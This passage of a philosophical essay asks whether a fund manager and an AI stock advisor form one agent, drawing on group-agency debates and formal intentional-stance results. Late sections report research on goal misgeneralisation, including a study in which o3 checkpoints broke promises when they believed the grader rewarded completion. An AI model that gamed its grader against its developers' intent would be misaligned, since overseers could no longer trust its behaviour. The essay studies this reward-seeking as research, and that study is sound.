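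The weakest step is the assumption about how strongly people respond. A low forecast and a high one can both come true for the same bank only if, over some range, raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the chance of a run by more than one point. It is unclear whether real depositors are that sensitive to a single published number. Researchers could test this with play money by publishing different forecasts at random and counting the runs that follow, but they could not do so with a real bank.

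## Whether the pair has beliefs and goals of its own

Depositors who want only to keep their savings and an AI system trained only for accuracy can together cause a bank run that no depositor wanted. Firms, armies and committees also do things that none of their members would have chosen. Philosophers disagree about whether such groups have beliefs and goals of their own. Anthony Quinton thought that when people say a group believes something, they are speaking metaphorically about what its members believe. Others think that some groups literally have beliefs. Most of their arguments are about groups of people, but with small changes they also apply to an operator and an advisor.

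### Navies and car makers

The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen argued in 2002 that organisations can be true believers in Dennett's sense. An observer who has read a navy's published rules of engagement can explain why its ships sometimes open fire. Under the conditions in the rules, the navy fires on anyone it believes to have hostile intent. An observer can also predict that the Ford Motor Company will discount its large vehicles when petrol prices rise, because Ford wants to avoid losing money on them and believes that people buy fewer of them when petrol is expensive. The observer can do both without knowing the names of any officers or executives.

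Tollefsen argues that anything we can reliably predict from the intentional stance is a believer, and that we can reliably predict some groups that way, so those groups are believers. Anyone who accepts interpretivism can't object that a navy has no brain or that a car company feels nothing, because interpretivism doesn't require a believer to have a brain or feelings.

If the argument works for Ford, it seems to work for the fund manager and the advisor. A forecaster can read the advisor's training objective and the fund's rules and predict that the pair will buy the best-placed stock up to the 5 per cent limit. But the examples show only that treating a group as one agent can work, not that it works better than treating the members as agents.

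### A committee that contradicts itself

Christian List and Philip Pettit tried to fill that gap in *Group Agency* (2011), with an argument that starts from a problem with voting. Suppose the fund has a three-person investment committee that will buy the biotech only if the drug trial will probably succeed and the fund could bear the loss if it failed.

| | The trial will probably succeed | The fund could bear a failure | Buy |
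|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. If each member is equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views on the premises, the dilemma arises in 6 of the 64 possible committees, or about 9 per cent.

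List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it allows members to hold any consistent views, gives every member equal weight, and decides each proposition in the same way, using only the members' views on that proposition.

The committee therefore has to give something up. It could vote on the two premises and accept whatever follows, but then it buys the biotech even though two of its three members oppose the purchase. It could vote only on the purchase, but then it doesn't buy and has no settled view about which premise is false. Or the members could discuss the contradiction until some of them change their votes. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argued that any group that avows purposes will face this dilemma and will have to resolve it by reasoning as a group. He concluded that such groups have minds of their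 own.

An observer who knew only that most members opposed buying the biotech would wrongly predict that a committee voting on each premise would decide against it. In that sense, the committee's judgment isn't just its members' judgments added together.

### A two-member version

A pair can divide up the questions, though it can't split into a majority and a minority. In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen (2019) discusses a case devised by Franz Dietrich and List in which two teams of experts each decide one premise, and the group reaches a conclusion that every member rejects.

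Suppose the fund's policy gives the advisor the final say on whether the trial will probably succeed, and the manager the final say on whether the fund could bear a failure. If both answers are yes, the manager must buy. Suppose the advisor also estimates the fund's risks, but that estimate doesn't count under the policy.

| | The trial will probably succeed | The fund could bear a failure | Buy |
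|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Yes (decisive) | No | No |
| Manager | No | Yes (decisive) | No |
| Pair | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The manager then buys a share despite thinking it a bad purchase, and the advisor's estimates also count against it. If all combinations of views are equally likely, this will happen on one Monday in sixteen, or about three times a year. A forecaster who assumes that at least one member must favour a purchase might give it a probability of 0.05 on those Mondays. A forecaster who attributes both decisive judgments to the pair might give it 0.95, and would score 2.9 nats better than the first each time, or 0.18 nats better averaged over all Mondays.

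The informed-operator model can still predict that the manager will buy, even though the manager doesn't believe the advisor's answer. The manager learns from the answer that the policy now requires a purchase, and that belief is enough for the prediction if the manager wants to keep to the policy, or just to keep the job.

The same reply applies to the navy example. Suppose no officer thinks the ship should fire, but the rules of engagement require it and the ship fires. The officers still believe they should follow the rules, and that belief predicts that the ship will fire. So even when a group acts on a conclusion that all its members reject, their other beliefs may explain why.

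### The driver and the car

Critics of Tollefsen's argument can object that when one system makes another's decisions, predicting the second system's behaviour really means interpreting the first. This objection is called the target challenge. For example, anyone following a car can predict that it will stop at a red light and pull away when the light turns green, but nobody concludes that the car has beliefs, because these are really predictions about the driver. In the same way, critics can say that when we predict what Ford or the navy will do, we are really interpreting Ford's executives or the navy's senior officers.

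The manager seems to control the trades because they place every order, but if they carry out all of the AI's answers without thinking, the AI seems to be in control. When both affect the trades, the pair resembles a driving instructor's car with two sets of pedals. We might need to know about both the instructor and the learner to predict where the car will go, but we still wouldn't say the car has beliefs.

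The challenge needs some limit, because the manager's neurons determine what the manager does, and without a limit the challenge would imply that the manager has no beliefs either. The obvious limit is to apply it only when we can interpret the other system as having beliefs of its own, which excludes neurons but includes a driver, who has beliefs about traffic lights.

Moen defends this distinction with the example of Linda, who denies that greenhouse-gas emissions cause global warming because she doesn't want to consume less. Her motives have distorted her stated belief, much as members' motives can distort a group's. But Linda doesn't contain smaller agents, each with its own plan for controlling what she says. The economists Richard Thaler and H. M. Shefrin modelled a person as an organisation with one farsighted planner and several short-sighted "doers", but Moen attributes the strategies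 in such models to the person as a whole.

The manager is certainly an agent. If the advisor isn't one, all the beliefs and goals are the manager's, as they would be for a driver using a satnav. If the advisor is one, there are two sets of beliefs and goals, but it doesn't follow that the pair has a third set of its own.

The comparison with a car is imperfect, though, because a working car goes where its driver wants, while the fund's policy can lead the pair to buy a share that neither member's judgments support. The target challenge therefore gives us a reason to look for an explanation in the members, but that explanation may not be as simple as "the driver saw a red light", and we may not find one.

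### What interpreting the pair adds

A critic can also accept that we sometimes interpret groups directly but deny that this shows they have beliefs. According to this objection, called the predictive power challenge, Ford may not qualify as having beliefs because, as with Dennett's lectern, attributing them doesn't improve our predictions. Once we know that Ford's executives want to avoid losses and expect fewer people to buy large vehicles, we can predict the discount, and it doesn't help to add that Ford expects this too.

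Comparing the pair model with the informed-operator model tests that challenge. The two models scored the same in the 100-choice example and fit the experiment with the two funds equally well. Under the fund's policy, the informed-operator model also predicts the purchase that neither member favours. The pair model has no advantage over a good account of the operator in any of these cases.

A defender of group beliefs could reply that the challenge depends on who we interpret first. Most people who predict that Ford will cut its prices know nothing about its executives. If they later learned what the executives thought, their forecast wouldn't improve, so the same reasoning would make the executives' beliefs superfluous.

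The members still have a better claim to come first, because a forecaster can predict much more by interpreting them. A forecaster who knows only the pair's goal can predict only the trades, but one who understands the manager can also predict what the manager will say about the biotech, and perhaps that the manager will resign if the fund keeps buying such shares.

In *Groups as fictional agents*, Moen (2023) appeals to Dennett's principle that we should attribute no more intelligence, rationality or consciousness to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. Moen allows that group agency can be a useful fiction. Theorists of international relations, for example, often model a country as an agent that wants to reduce its defence spending but worries about what a rival will do, without thinking it really is an agent. Someone who shares Dennett's view of centres of gravity might ask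 what the word "fiction" adds if the forecasts are good. But Dennett's principle gives a reason to prefer the informed-operator model when the two models predict equally well, since everyone already accepts that the manager has beliefs.

### Two kinds of dictator

List and Pettit themselves say that not every group is an agent. As Moen explains, a group ruled by a dictator has no attitudes of its own, because its attitudes are the dictator's. The same is true of a group that always adopts the view of one subgroup.

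That rules out the pair when the manager follows all of the advisor's answers or ignores them all, because one member's goal is then enough to predict the trades. The advisor is in effect the dictator in the first case, and the manager is in the second. The people who rely most completely on an AI advisor are therefore among the worst candidates for forming a pair with beliefs and goals of its own.

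In the 100-choice example, the pair model beat the better of the two single-goal models by the most when the operator split the conflicts evenly. But an even split doesn't show that the pair has its own goal, because an operator who was just switching between the two goals by tossing a coin could produce the same split.

To tell a coin-tosser from an agent that weighs two aims, a forecaster can vary how much is at stake. The agent in that example put a weight of 2.02 on the advisor's objective and 0.92 on the operator's goal, and so sided with the advisor in 75 per cent of conflicts. If the advisor's preferred option were twice as much better than usual by the advisor's objective, the odds of choosing it would be

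e^(2 × 2.02 − 0.92) ≈ 23 to 1

or about 96 per cent. Someone who followed the advisor at random three times in four would still do so 75 per cent of the time.

If the operator's choices followed the stakes in this way, it would be good evidence that something was weighing the two aims, but that something could be the operator. If the advisor's answers reveal how large the difference is, a person who trusts the advisor will sensibly give more weight to a strong recommendation than to a weak one. The experiment would be more informative if the answers only named the recommended option and the operator could not judge the stakes any other way. A person who merely trusted the advisor would then have no reason to follow it more often when more was at stake, but neither would the pair, unless some other information about the stakes affected the choice. It is therefore hard to design an experiment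 that the pair could pass and the informed operator could not.

### Accepting without believing

Some philosophers agree that groups have attitudes but deny that these attitudes are beliefs. They distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as true for some purpose. A lawyer can accept a client's story for the length of a trial without believing it. People can decide to accept something for practical reasons, but they can't simply decide to believe it.

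Ford would discount its large vehicles whether it believed that sales would fall or only accepted this as a basis for planning, so the discount alone can't show that Ford has a belief. An interpretivist could count both belief and acceptance as attitudes that the intentional stance reveals, but would then give up the claim that the stance shows groups to be believers.

Looking at more of the group's behaviour might help distinguish belief from acceptance. Someone who believes that the trial will succeed will rely on that belief in many situations, whereas someone who accepts it for one purpose may not. Under the fund's policy, the manager buys the biotech on Monday morning, and that afternoon might bet their own savings on the trial failing. The assumption that it will succeed affects only the fund's order. If the pair has any attitude to the trial, it looks much more like acceptance than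 belief.

### Members who don't say what they think

Moen's main objection to group agents is that members have reasons to be dishonest. In the committee of three, member B expects the trial to succeed but is against buying the biotech. If the committee votes on the premises and B votes honestly, it buys. If B pretends to expect the trial to fail, the committee votes two to one that it will fail and doesn't buy. The committee is then on record as expecting failure, although two of its three members expect success.

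A forecaster who treated the committee as a rational agent would assume it has the evidence its members have, and so wrongly predict that it would expect success. To understand what happened, the forecaster has to look at B's motives. Moen calls this moving to the physical stance, because the members are the physical parts of the group.

Moen's own example is less convincing. All the members of a political party know that greenhouse-gas emissions cause global warming, but two thirds of them vote to deny it because they don't want the party to support policies to cut emissions. Those members also reject the other premise, that if emissions cause warming then the party should support such policies. The party would therefore not have supported the policies even if everyone had voted honestly. Moen answers that lying is still an easy precaution in case other members change their minds.

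The same problem affects the purchase that neither the manager nor the advisor favours. The manager expects the trial to fail but thinks the fund could bear the loss. An honest answer commits the manager to a purchase that looks foolish, but by saying that the fund couldn't bear the loss, the manager can prevent the purchase without openly breaking the policy. So the most promising example of a joint belief depends on the manager caring more about answering honestly than about the fund's returns.

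The manager could also leave the biotech off the list of stocks. Moen argues that people who control which questions a group considers can effectively control the result, even if the group's final judgments don't match any one person's. A manager who chooses the list, asks the question and places the order has a lot of control, even if the advisor decides which stock on the list is best.

List and Pettit recognised the danger and looked for ways to ensure that each member does best by being honest. They showed that a procedure achieves this if it treats each proposition independently and if extra support for a proposition never causes the group to reject it. But when the propositions are logically connected, as they are here, reasonable procedures satisfy those conditions only if the members care about the right things. If B cared about getting each premise right and not about the purchase,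 B would have no reason to lie. They admitted that changing what people care about is difficult, and suggested that the desire for other people's esteem might help. Moen replies that group agency then depends on an idealised picture of people.

An AI advisor may be easier to keep honest than a human committee member, because developers choose what its training rewards. If they score its forecasts only when nobody reads them, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, it has no incentive to misreport the trial to influence a purchase. But training that rewards an advisor for the manager's trades gives it a strong incentive to exaggerate. Neither kind of training changes the manager's incentives.

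Moen shows that dishonest members can ruin predictions about a group, but not how often they do. A group might behave predictably for years before one of its members has a good enough reason to lie. Individuals make mistakes too, as List and Pettit point out, and we still attribute beliefs to them. The objection is strongest for groups whose members often want different things. This is a problem for the pair model, because the pair's goal should also be easiest to distinguish from the operator's when the members want different things.

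### Replacing the members

The best reply to the predictive power challenge is that Ford would probably cut its prices whoever its executives were. Someone who interprets the current executives can predict the discount but, like Dennett's Martians, may not realise that other executives would have done the same. Pettit and Frank Jackson defended the related view that detailed and broad explanations give complementary information, and that the better one to use depends on what we want to know.

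Replacing the members can give the pair model a large advantage. Suppose ten managers hold the post in turn, and each makes 50 trades with the same advisor. An informed-operator model might need two adjustable numbers for each manager, one for the manager's own inclinations and one for their trust in the advisor. Using the same penalty as before, half of ln n nats for each number, the total is

10 × 2 × ½ ln 50 ≈ 39 nats

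A pair model that uses the same two numbers throughout has a penalty of only 2 × ½ ln 500, or 6.2 nats. If the managers all trade alike, the pair model is ahead by about 33 nats.

But a defender of the informed-operator model can also say that anyone who holds this post wants to keep to the fund's policy and trusts the advisor to a certain degree, instead of describing ten managers separately. This description needs only two numbers too, so the pair model no longer has an advantage.

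We would still want to know why ten different people behave so similarly. Perhaps the firm hires people who like the advisor and dismisses those who ignore it, in which case the goal may belong to the firm rather than the pair. Replacing each member of the pair in turn with one that has different aims helps show where the goal comes from.

| Trades after replacing the manager | Trades after replacing the advisor | Most likely source of the goal |
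|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | The advisor's objective |
| Different | Same | The manager |
| Same | Same | The fund's rules, or the firm |
| Different | Different | The combination of manager and advisor |

Only the last row suggests that the goal belongs to this particular pair. But the informed-operator model also predicts that result, because a manager with other goals would use the same advice differently, and a manager with another advisor would form different beliefs. The replies to the predictive power challenge therefore show that interpreting a pair can be quicker and can draw attention to what would stay the same if its members changed. They don't include a case where an account of the pair predicts behaviour that a careful account of its members doesn't.

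A forecaster who knows the advisor's objective and the fund's rules but has never met the manager may still predict best by treating the pair as one agent. The same is true of someone betting on a chess beginner who uses a strong engine. In Dennett's view, having a goal may consist only in being usefully predicted this way, and two such patterns can be real at once. Moen would call the pair's goal a theoretical fiction. Dennett and Moen could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether that goal is real.

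### Looking inside the group

So far, both sides have judged groups by how well we can predict what they do. But a system might behave exactly like an agent without being one. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body with no brain, controlled by radio from a computer on Mars. We could predict the body's behaviour from the intentional stance as well as any person's, but it seems to be a puppet and not a believer. When trading, a manager who carries out an advisor's every answer is a little like this body, although the manager has a brain and could stop.

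Strohmaier (2019), in *Two theories of group agency*, argues that interpretivism has a special problem with groups. In the paper's example, a philosophy department fills its committees by drawing names at random, and the teaching committee and the public engagement committee happen to get the same five members. Someone then sends an unsigned email inviting the whole department to the pub. The two committees behave identically because they have the same members, yet the members know that the public engagement committee decided to send the invitation.

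An interpretivist can reply that the members would say so if anyone asked, and that what a group is disposed to do also counts. Strohmaier therefore changes the example. The university's rules now allow each committee to dissolve itself or the other simply by intending to. At a joint meeting, the members agree to let a coin decide which committee will dissolve which. When the coin lands, each committee forms the intention to dissolve itself, and both cease to exist at once. Afterwards no committee is left to question, and beforehand nobody could have known how the coin would land. The members know what each committee intended, but neither committee's outward behaviour reveals it.

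The interpretivist could say there was no fact about which committee intended what. Strohmaier thinks this is implausible because everyone at the meeting would tell the same story. The example is so contrived that some interpretivists may be happy to accept the odd result, but a less contrived version could easily arise in finance. If the same manager and advisor invest for a pension fund and a charity through one account, the manager's notes would show which client a purchase was meant to serve, even if the trades alone may not.

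Strohmaier prefers functionalism, the view that to have a belief or desire is to have an internal state with the right causes and effects. For example, evidence of rain produces the belief that it will rain, and that belief, together with a desire to stay dry, leads someone to carry an umbrella. A functionalist would ask whether anything inside the pair has the causes and effects of a desire for the week's best-placed stock. That state could be spread across the advisor's network, the fund's written policy and the manager's habits, as long as these parts worked together in the right way.

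Strohmaier suggests that an intention might also have to be connected to the group's representation of itself, which is how the members can tell one committee's decision from the other's. The manager may well think of "the system and me" as a team, but nothing in the manager's case suggests that the advisor, which only ranks fifty stocks, represents the pair. However, this is only one option Strohmaier mentions, and functionalists haven't agreed on which internal states a group would need.

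Strohmaier also proposes that a member's action counts as the group's outward behaviour only if it engages with something outside the group. The trade is then part of the pair's behaviour, but the advisor's answer isn't, because it passes from one member to the other. A strict interpretivist, who judges the pair only from the outside, therefore couldn't use the answer as evidence of what the pair wants. A forecaster using the informed-operator model can use the answer, since it comes from outside the manager. This gives the model a practical advantage whenever the forecaster can read the advice.

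Corver (2025), in *Explaining collective agency*, defends a version of interpretivism that avoids this handicap. Corver holds that we can interpret an organised group accurately only by looking inside it, and that our main evidence should be the beliefs, desires and intentions of the members involved in its internal processes. For the pair, that would mean asking the manager for odds on the biotech, reading the fund's policy and finding out what the advisor's training rewarded.

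This seems sensible, and it would quickly show that the strange purchase came from a division of authority, not shared enthusiasm for the biotech. But it also supplies everything the informed-operator model needs. Looking inside the pair should make attributions of joint beliefs more accurate but less necessary for prediction.

### Hybrid agents

Some philosophers have argued directly that people and AI systems can form agents together. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) gives three criteria:

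- The human and the AI have aligned goals.
- Their abilities are complementary, so that together they can do things that neither could do alone.
- Their interaction is stable, and they keep adjusting to each other when circumstances change.

In a hybrid agent, both the whole system and the human in it are supposed to be agents, and the human keeps control of the system's goals. This differs from a group of AIs trading shares independently, where each AI may be an agent but the group isn't, and from a human body, where the whole person is an agent but the cells aren't.

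One of the paper's examples is a flood rescue by autonomous drones and human operators. The AI departs from the standard protocol to prioritise evacuating civilians over dealing with a fire. The paper presents this flexibility as a sign that the system as a whole has agency. However, operators who wanted to save lives and trusted the drones' assessment would have made the same decision, so the informed-operator model explains the example equally well.

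These criteria might count too many things as part of a person's mind, a problem philosophers call cognitive bloat. A scholar may need Google and Wikipedia to write a paper, but it would be absurd to say that the scholar's mind includes Google's servers. Robert Rupert argued that human memory and external records are too different to count as the same kind of thing. For example, old memories can make it harder to learn something new, but old entries in a notebook don't interfere with new ones.

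*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* replies that an AI system that adapts to its user isn't like a notebook. It also sets a stricter condition: a component counts as part of the agent only if it is inseparable from how the whole system processes information and the whole system couldn't do without it. The fund manager's advisor probably fails this condition, because the manager asks it only one question a week and could replace it with a competitor's product within a week. A radiologist and an AI system that learn from each other's mistakes every day, another of the paper's examples, come closer to meeting it.

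Another objection is that people and AI systems can't understand each other well enough to act together. Critics who follow the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer hold that real understanding requires lived experience, so an AI can only be a tool. The paper answers that acting together requires reliable mutual adjustment, not shared experience. For example, the radiologist learns what the system's confidence levels mean and where it tends to go wrong. This is a reasonable answer to the demand for shared experience, but it doesn't show that mutual adjustment is enough to create a new agent, since people also learn the quirks of an old car without forming a new agent with it.

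The criterion of aligned goals also makes the theory harder to test by prediction. A test needs the human's and the AI's goals to conflict, but the theory treats that conflict as a reason to deny that they are one agent. For example, a manager who wants steady income and an advisor rewarded for naming the week's winner wouldn't count as a hybrid agent. If their goals were aligned, they would qualify more easily, but then the manager's own goal would predict the same trades as the joint one.

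## Several goals that fit the same behaviour

Another obstacle to testing, besides aligned goals, is that any behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and goals, some of them absurd. The claim that a pair acts as if it wanted the week's best-placed stock may therefore be true but uninformative.

### Every system has an interpretation

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, worked out how much freedom an observer has in attributing goals to a system. They describe the system only by how likely it is to take each action after any history of observations and actions. They then connect it to an imagined environment that receives its actions, sends back observations, and produces a success signal that the system never sees.

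The imagined environment represents the beliefs and goal an observer might attribute to the system, so it needn't resemble the real world. The observer may attribute them if no other behaviour would be more likely than the system's to succeed at least once in that environment. For the pair, the actions are trades and the observations are prices and news. One candidate environment is a market in which success means holding the week's best-placed stock.

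Every system, including the manager, the lectern and a tossed coin, has at least one permissible interpretation of this kind, in which it acts in an environment where it can never succeed. All behaviour is then equally good and therefore optimal.

A stricter requirement is that the system's behaviour be the *only* optimal one. McGregor and colleagues proved that some environment meets this requirement if and only if the behaviour is deterministic. If choosing at random between two acts is optimal, always choosing either one is also optimal, so the random behaviour isn't the only optimum. For any deterministic behaviour, the observer can imagine an environment where the first departure from it makes success impossible. A manager who always buys what the advisor names can therefore be given beliefs and goals for which only those trades are optimal, and so can a manager who buys stocks in alphabetical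 order.

The result changes if the system's abilities are limited. Suppose a driver has to take the second exit but can't tell the exits apart or remember passing one. Always turning off fails, and so does never turning off. The best strategy for a driver with these limits, and the only optimal one, is to turn off with probability one half at each exit, which succeeds one time in four.

McGregor and colleagues also asked how the attributed beliefs should change as the system learns more. Suppose an observer says that the pair wants to hold a week's winner at least once. The pair's first purchase has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and nobody reveals the result. The following week, a utility will win if the first purchase won, and the biotech will win if it lost. The pair should buy the biotech, even though the utility is more likely to win, because a second win adds nothing and the pair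 only needs a win if its first purchase lost. It therefore acts as if it were certain that the first purchase had lost.

This is "value-laden filtering", in which an observer updates the attributed beliefs by Bayes' rule on the latest observations and on the assumption that success hasn't happened yet. This is always possible for a system without limits on its abilities. The observer can also avoid the strange certainty by attributing a slightly different goal, in which only the first success counts. The trades fit both descriptions. If asked, the manager would still say there was a 90 per cent chance that the first purchase won, so beliefs inferred from optimal trades needn't match the odds people report.

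In the companion paper with the proofs, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), the same researchers question whether anyone can distinguish agents from other systems by their behaviour, as Orseau and colleagues tried to do. But Orseau and colleagues can penalise goals that need long descriptions, and an environment that punishes every departure from a year of trades needs a description about as long as the list of trades. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot determine which permissible attribution is better. The framework therefore does not rule out Dennett's comparative test, but it does show that being able to attribute beliefs and goals to a pair is no evidence that the pair is special.

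*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) proposes a test for an observer who knows the system's internal workings. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world.) The test checks whether each internal state can consistently stand for a belief and whether the system's action is the best one given that belief, without comparing predictions. For example, if one state of the advisor's network stands for a 0.7 chance that the drug trial will succeed, and news arrives that is twice as likely if the trial will succeed as if it won't, the next state has to stand for a chance of 0.82.

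The beliefs have to be consistent, but they don't have to be correct, so an advisor with a badly wrong picture of the market could pass. This test is stricter than fitting the trades because it constrains the system's internal states. But it is almost useless for a real manager, because nobody can record a manager's internal states and a manager doesn't update exactly by Bayes' rule. Passing the test also wouldn't identify a single set of beliefs and goals, since a system can have several consistent interpretations.

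### Three goals for one advisor

Goals that fit the observed behaviour equally well can lead to different predictions about conditions that haven't arisen yet. Suppose the advisor has to choose between the biotech from the opening case, whose fortunes depend on its drug trial, and the utility, which pays a small dividend. The advisor might be aiming for the best expected place, which its training rewarded, or for the best expected return, or it might name whichever share moves most.

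| What the advisor aims for | Trial has a 0.5 chance | Trial has a 0.7 chance | Trial has a 0.9 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best expected place | Utility | Biotech | Biotech |
| Best expected return | Utility | Utility | Biotech |
| Most volatile share | Biotech | Biotech | Biotech |

If every trial in the record had a 0.9 chance of success, all three goals would fit perfectly, and maximum entropy goal-directedness would give them the same score. A trial with a 0.7 chance distinguishes expected return from the other two, and a trial with a 0.5 chance distinguishes place from volatility.

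MacDermott and colleagues list this among the limits of their measure, since a goal's score can change when the conditions do. Two nearly identical systems can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them into different surroundings. They suggest that a true goal might keep predicting behaviour well after the conditions change, while a spurious goal fits only because it happened to coincide with the true one.

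Different beliefs can also fit the same behaviour, even if everyone agrees about the goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments work. The first works for 60 per cent of patients and the second for 40 per cent. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients whose blood pressure another drug holds at a fixed level. On one model of the disease that fits all the data, the first treatment works for 80 per cent of these patients and the second for 20 per cent. On another model that fits equally well, the first works for 40 per cent and the second for 80 per cent. Someone watching the AI's earlier choices couldn't tell which model it had learned, so they couldn't know which treatment it would choose for these patients.

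Their mathematics also shows that an observer can sometimes rule out certain decisions in advance, most easily when the new condition was already common in the old data. A forecaster who has seen many trials at 0.5 can do this much better for a new trial at 0.5 than one who has seen only trials at 0.9.

### The coin at the end of the level

Machine learning researchers call this problem goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

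"Reach the coin" and "go right" had predicted the same behaviour until then. The agent might also have wanted to reach the wall at the end, so the researchers built a wall it could walk through. It went through and kept going right all 114 times it got there. This test is a good example of how to separate candidate goals, because it made "reach the wall" and "go right" predict different behaviour while changing almost nothing else.

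The experiment is also relevant to pairs, because its agent consisted of an actor and a critic. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that this arrangement can count as a single agent maximising reward. Yet when the agent stood next to the wall, the critic gave its highest predictions and the actor still walked on. A single goal that describes two components together during training can therefore fail to describe them when the surroundings change.

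Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar fix: agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them elsewhere. So a forecaster who wants to know whether the fund's advisor learned about place or volatility should check whether its training included weeks when the two pointed to different stocks.

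Success rates alone can make the failure look like partial success. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels, only slightly more than the 55.5 per cent for a program that just kept moving right, jumping at random.

### What recent systems learned to pursue

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes two ways an AI system can end up with the wrong goal. In misspecification, developers give it an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In misgeneralisation, it learns the wrong general lesson from its training. The fund's advisor could have both problems. Rewarding it for place when the manager wants steady income is misspecification. If it learned to name volatile shares when training rewarded place, that would be misgeneralisation. A forecaster who starts from the training objective allows for misspecification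 but not for misgeneralisation.

Recent experiments show systems pursuing a correlate of the objective, a mixture of old and new objectives, or something close to the reward itself. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports an example of the first, in which some simulated mice trained to find cheese in a corner went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, although nobody had rewarded them for reaching the corner itself.

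Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found a mixture of goals. They trained 108 agents to reach a particular coloured shape in a maze, most of them on one shape and then another. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, in 276 combinations that included colours and shapes no agent had trained on. They used three quarters of the combinations to give every object a score for each agent. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 90 per cent of the remaining combinations.

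The agents therefore had coherent preferences, but not simply for what they were last trained to pursue. Features of the first goal still attracted them somewhat after the second round of training, shape usually mattered more than colour, and reversing the order of training could change the result considerably. An advisor trained first on returns and later on places might likewise still favour high returns. These are tiny agents in toy mazes, so the experiment is better evidence that predictions based on the latest training objective can be wrong than of how wrong they would be for a commercial system.

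For large language models, the best evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a model does what its developers intend or what it believes the grader, the automatic process that scores its answers, will reward. The two usually favour the same behaviour, so the researchers separated them by training two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other's said the reverse. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise.

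The models were unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3, saved partway through training, that had received no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Knowing which documents a copy had read would improve a forecast of its choice by about 0.35 nats for the late version and only 0.015 for the early one.

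So more training had made the model's behaviour depend more on what it believed about its reward. This may not hold for released models or for tasks unlike these. But such dependence is a third possibility, which we would not infer from the toy agents or the fund's advisor as described so far.

### Design or desire

A forecaster who expects the advisor to name the biotech because training rewarded good places seems to be taking the design stance, which doesn't require attributing beliefs to the advisor. Brown and Young's work is the best support for this reading, because they also built a method that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. The method simulates how a few numbers would change during training, without modelling what the agent believes is in the maze.

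Yet the training objective doesn't list the right answer for a future week. To get from "training rewarded good places" to "it will name the biotech", the forecaster has to work out which stock looks best given what the advisor has seen. If the advisor has read a false report that the trial failed, the forecaster should expect it to name the utility. People predict someone with a goal and a mistaken belief in the same way. Dennett's stances aren't exclusive, so the advisor could be predictable both from its training objective and from its beliefs and goals.

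A false report can't settle the matter, though. We can explain why an alarm clock set to the wrong time rings at the wrong time without saying it was misinformed. The mathematical tests don't help much because Orseau and colleagues and Biehl and Virgo both deliberately left out the design stance. Orseau and colleagues point out that a mechanical description of a go-playing network is very long, while "it wants to win at go" is short, but "its makers trained it to win at go" is just as short.

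The two stances would predict different behaviour if somebody changed what the advisor believed about its reward without rewarding any new behaviour. Suppose the advisor is a language model, and its owner trains two copies on different documents using Højmark and colleagues' method. In the first copy's documents, the grader scores places and managers want returns. In the second copy's documents, the opposite is true. Both copies then consider the biotech at 0.7. If both name it, their shared history of reward predicts the answers, and beliefs about the grader don't improve the prediction. If the first names the biotech and the second names the utility, a forecaster predicts better by considering what each copy believes.

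The documents described only what various people and graders preferred, and never showed a model acting on it. To predict a broken promise from them, a forecaster has to suppose that the model believed them and acted accordingly. Reading documents is a kind of training and can be counted as part of the design, but this is therefore a weak defence of the design stance. The intentional stance looks like the better choice for the late version of o3 on that task. The design stance is probably enough for an advisor that only ranks fifty stocks and represents nothing about its grader.

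This matters for joint goals because a forecaster who knows the training objective can predict the manager's trades better, even when taking only the design stance towards the advisor.

### Changing one part at a time

Experimenters can separate the four models by changing only one part of the arrangement. Suppose the manager must buy either the biotech or the utility, wants steady income, and behaves like the operator in the 100-choice example. On an ordinary Monday, the trial has a 0.7 chance of success and the advisor names the biotech. The table gives each model's probability that the manager buys the biotech, using the numbers fitted to that example.

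| Condition | Operator-alone | Advisor-only | Informed-operator | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Monday | 33% | 87% | 75% | 75% |
| New advisor, trained on expected return, names the utility | 33% | 13% | 5% | 5% |
| New manager, who enjoys a gamble | 67% | 87% | 95% | 95% |
| No answer from the advisor, but the manager knows the trial's odds | 33% | 87% | 29% | 75% |
| Trial at 0.5, but the advisor still names the biotech | 33% | 13% | 75% | 5% |

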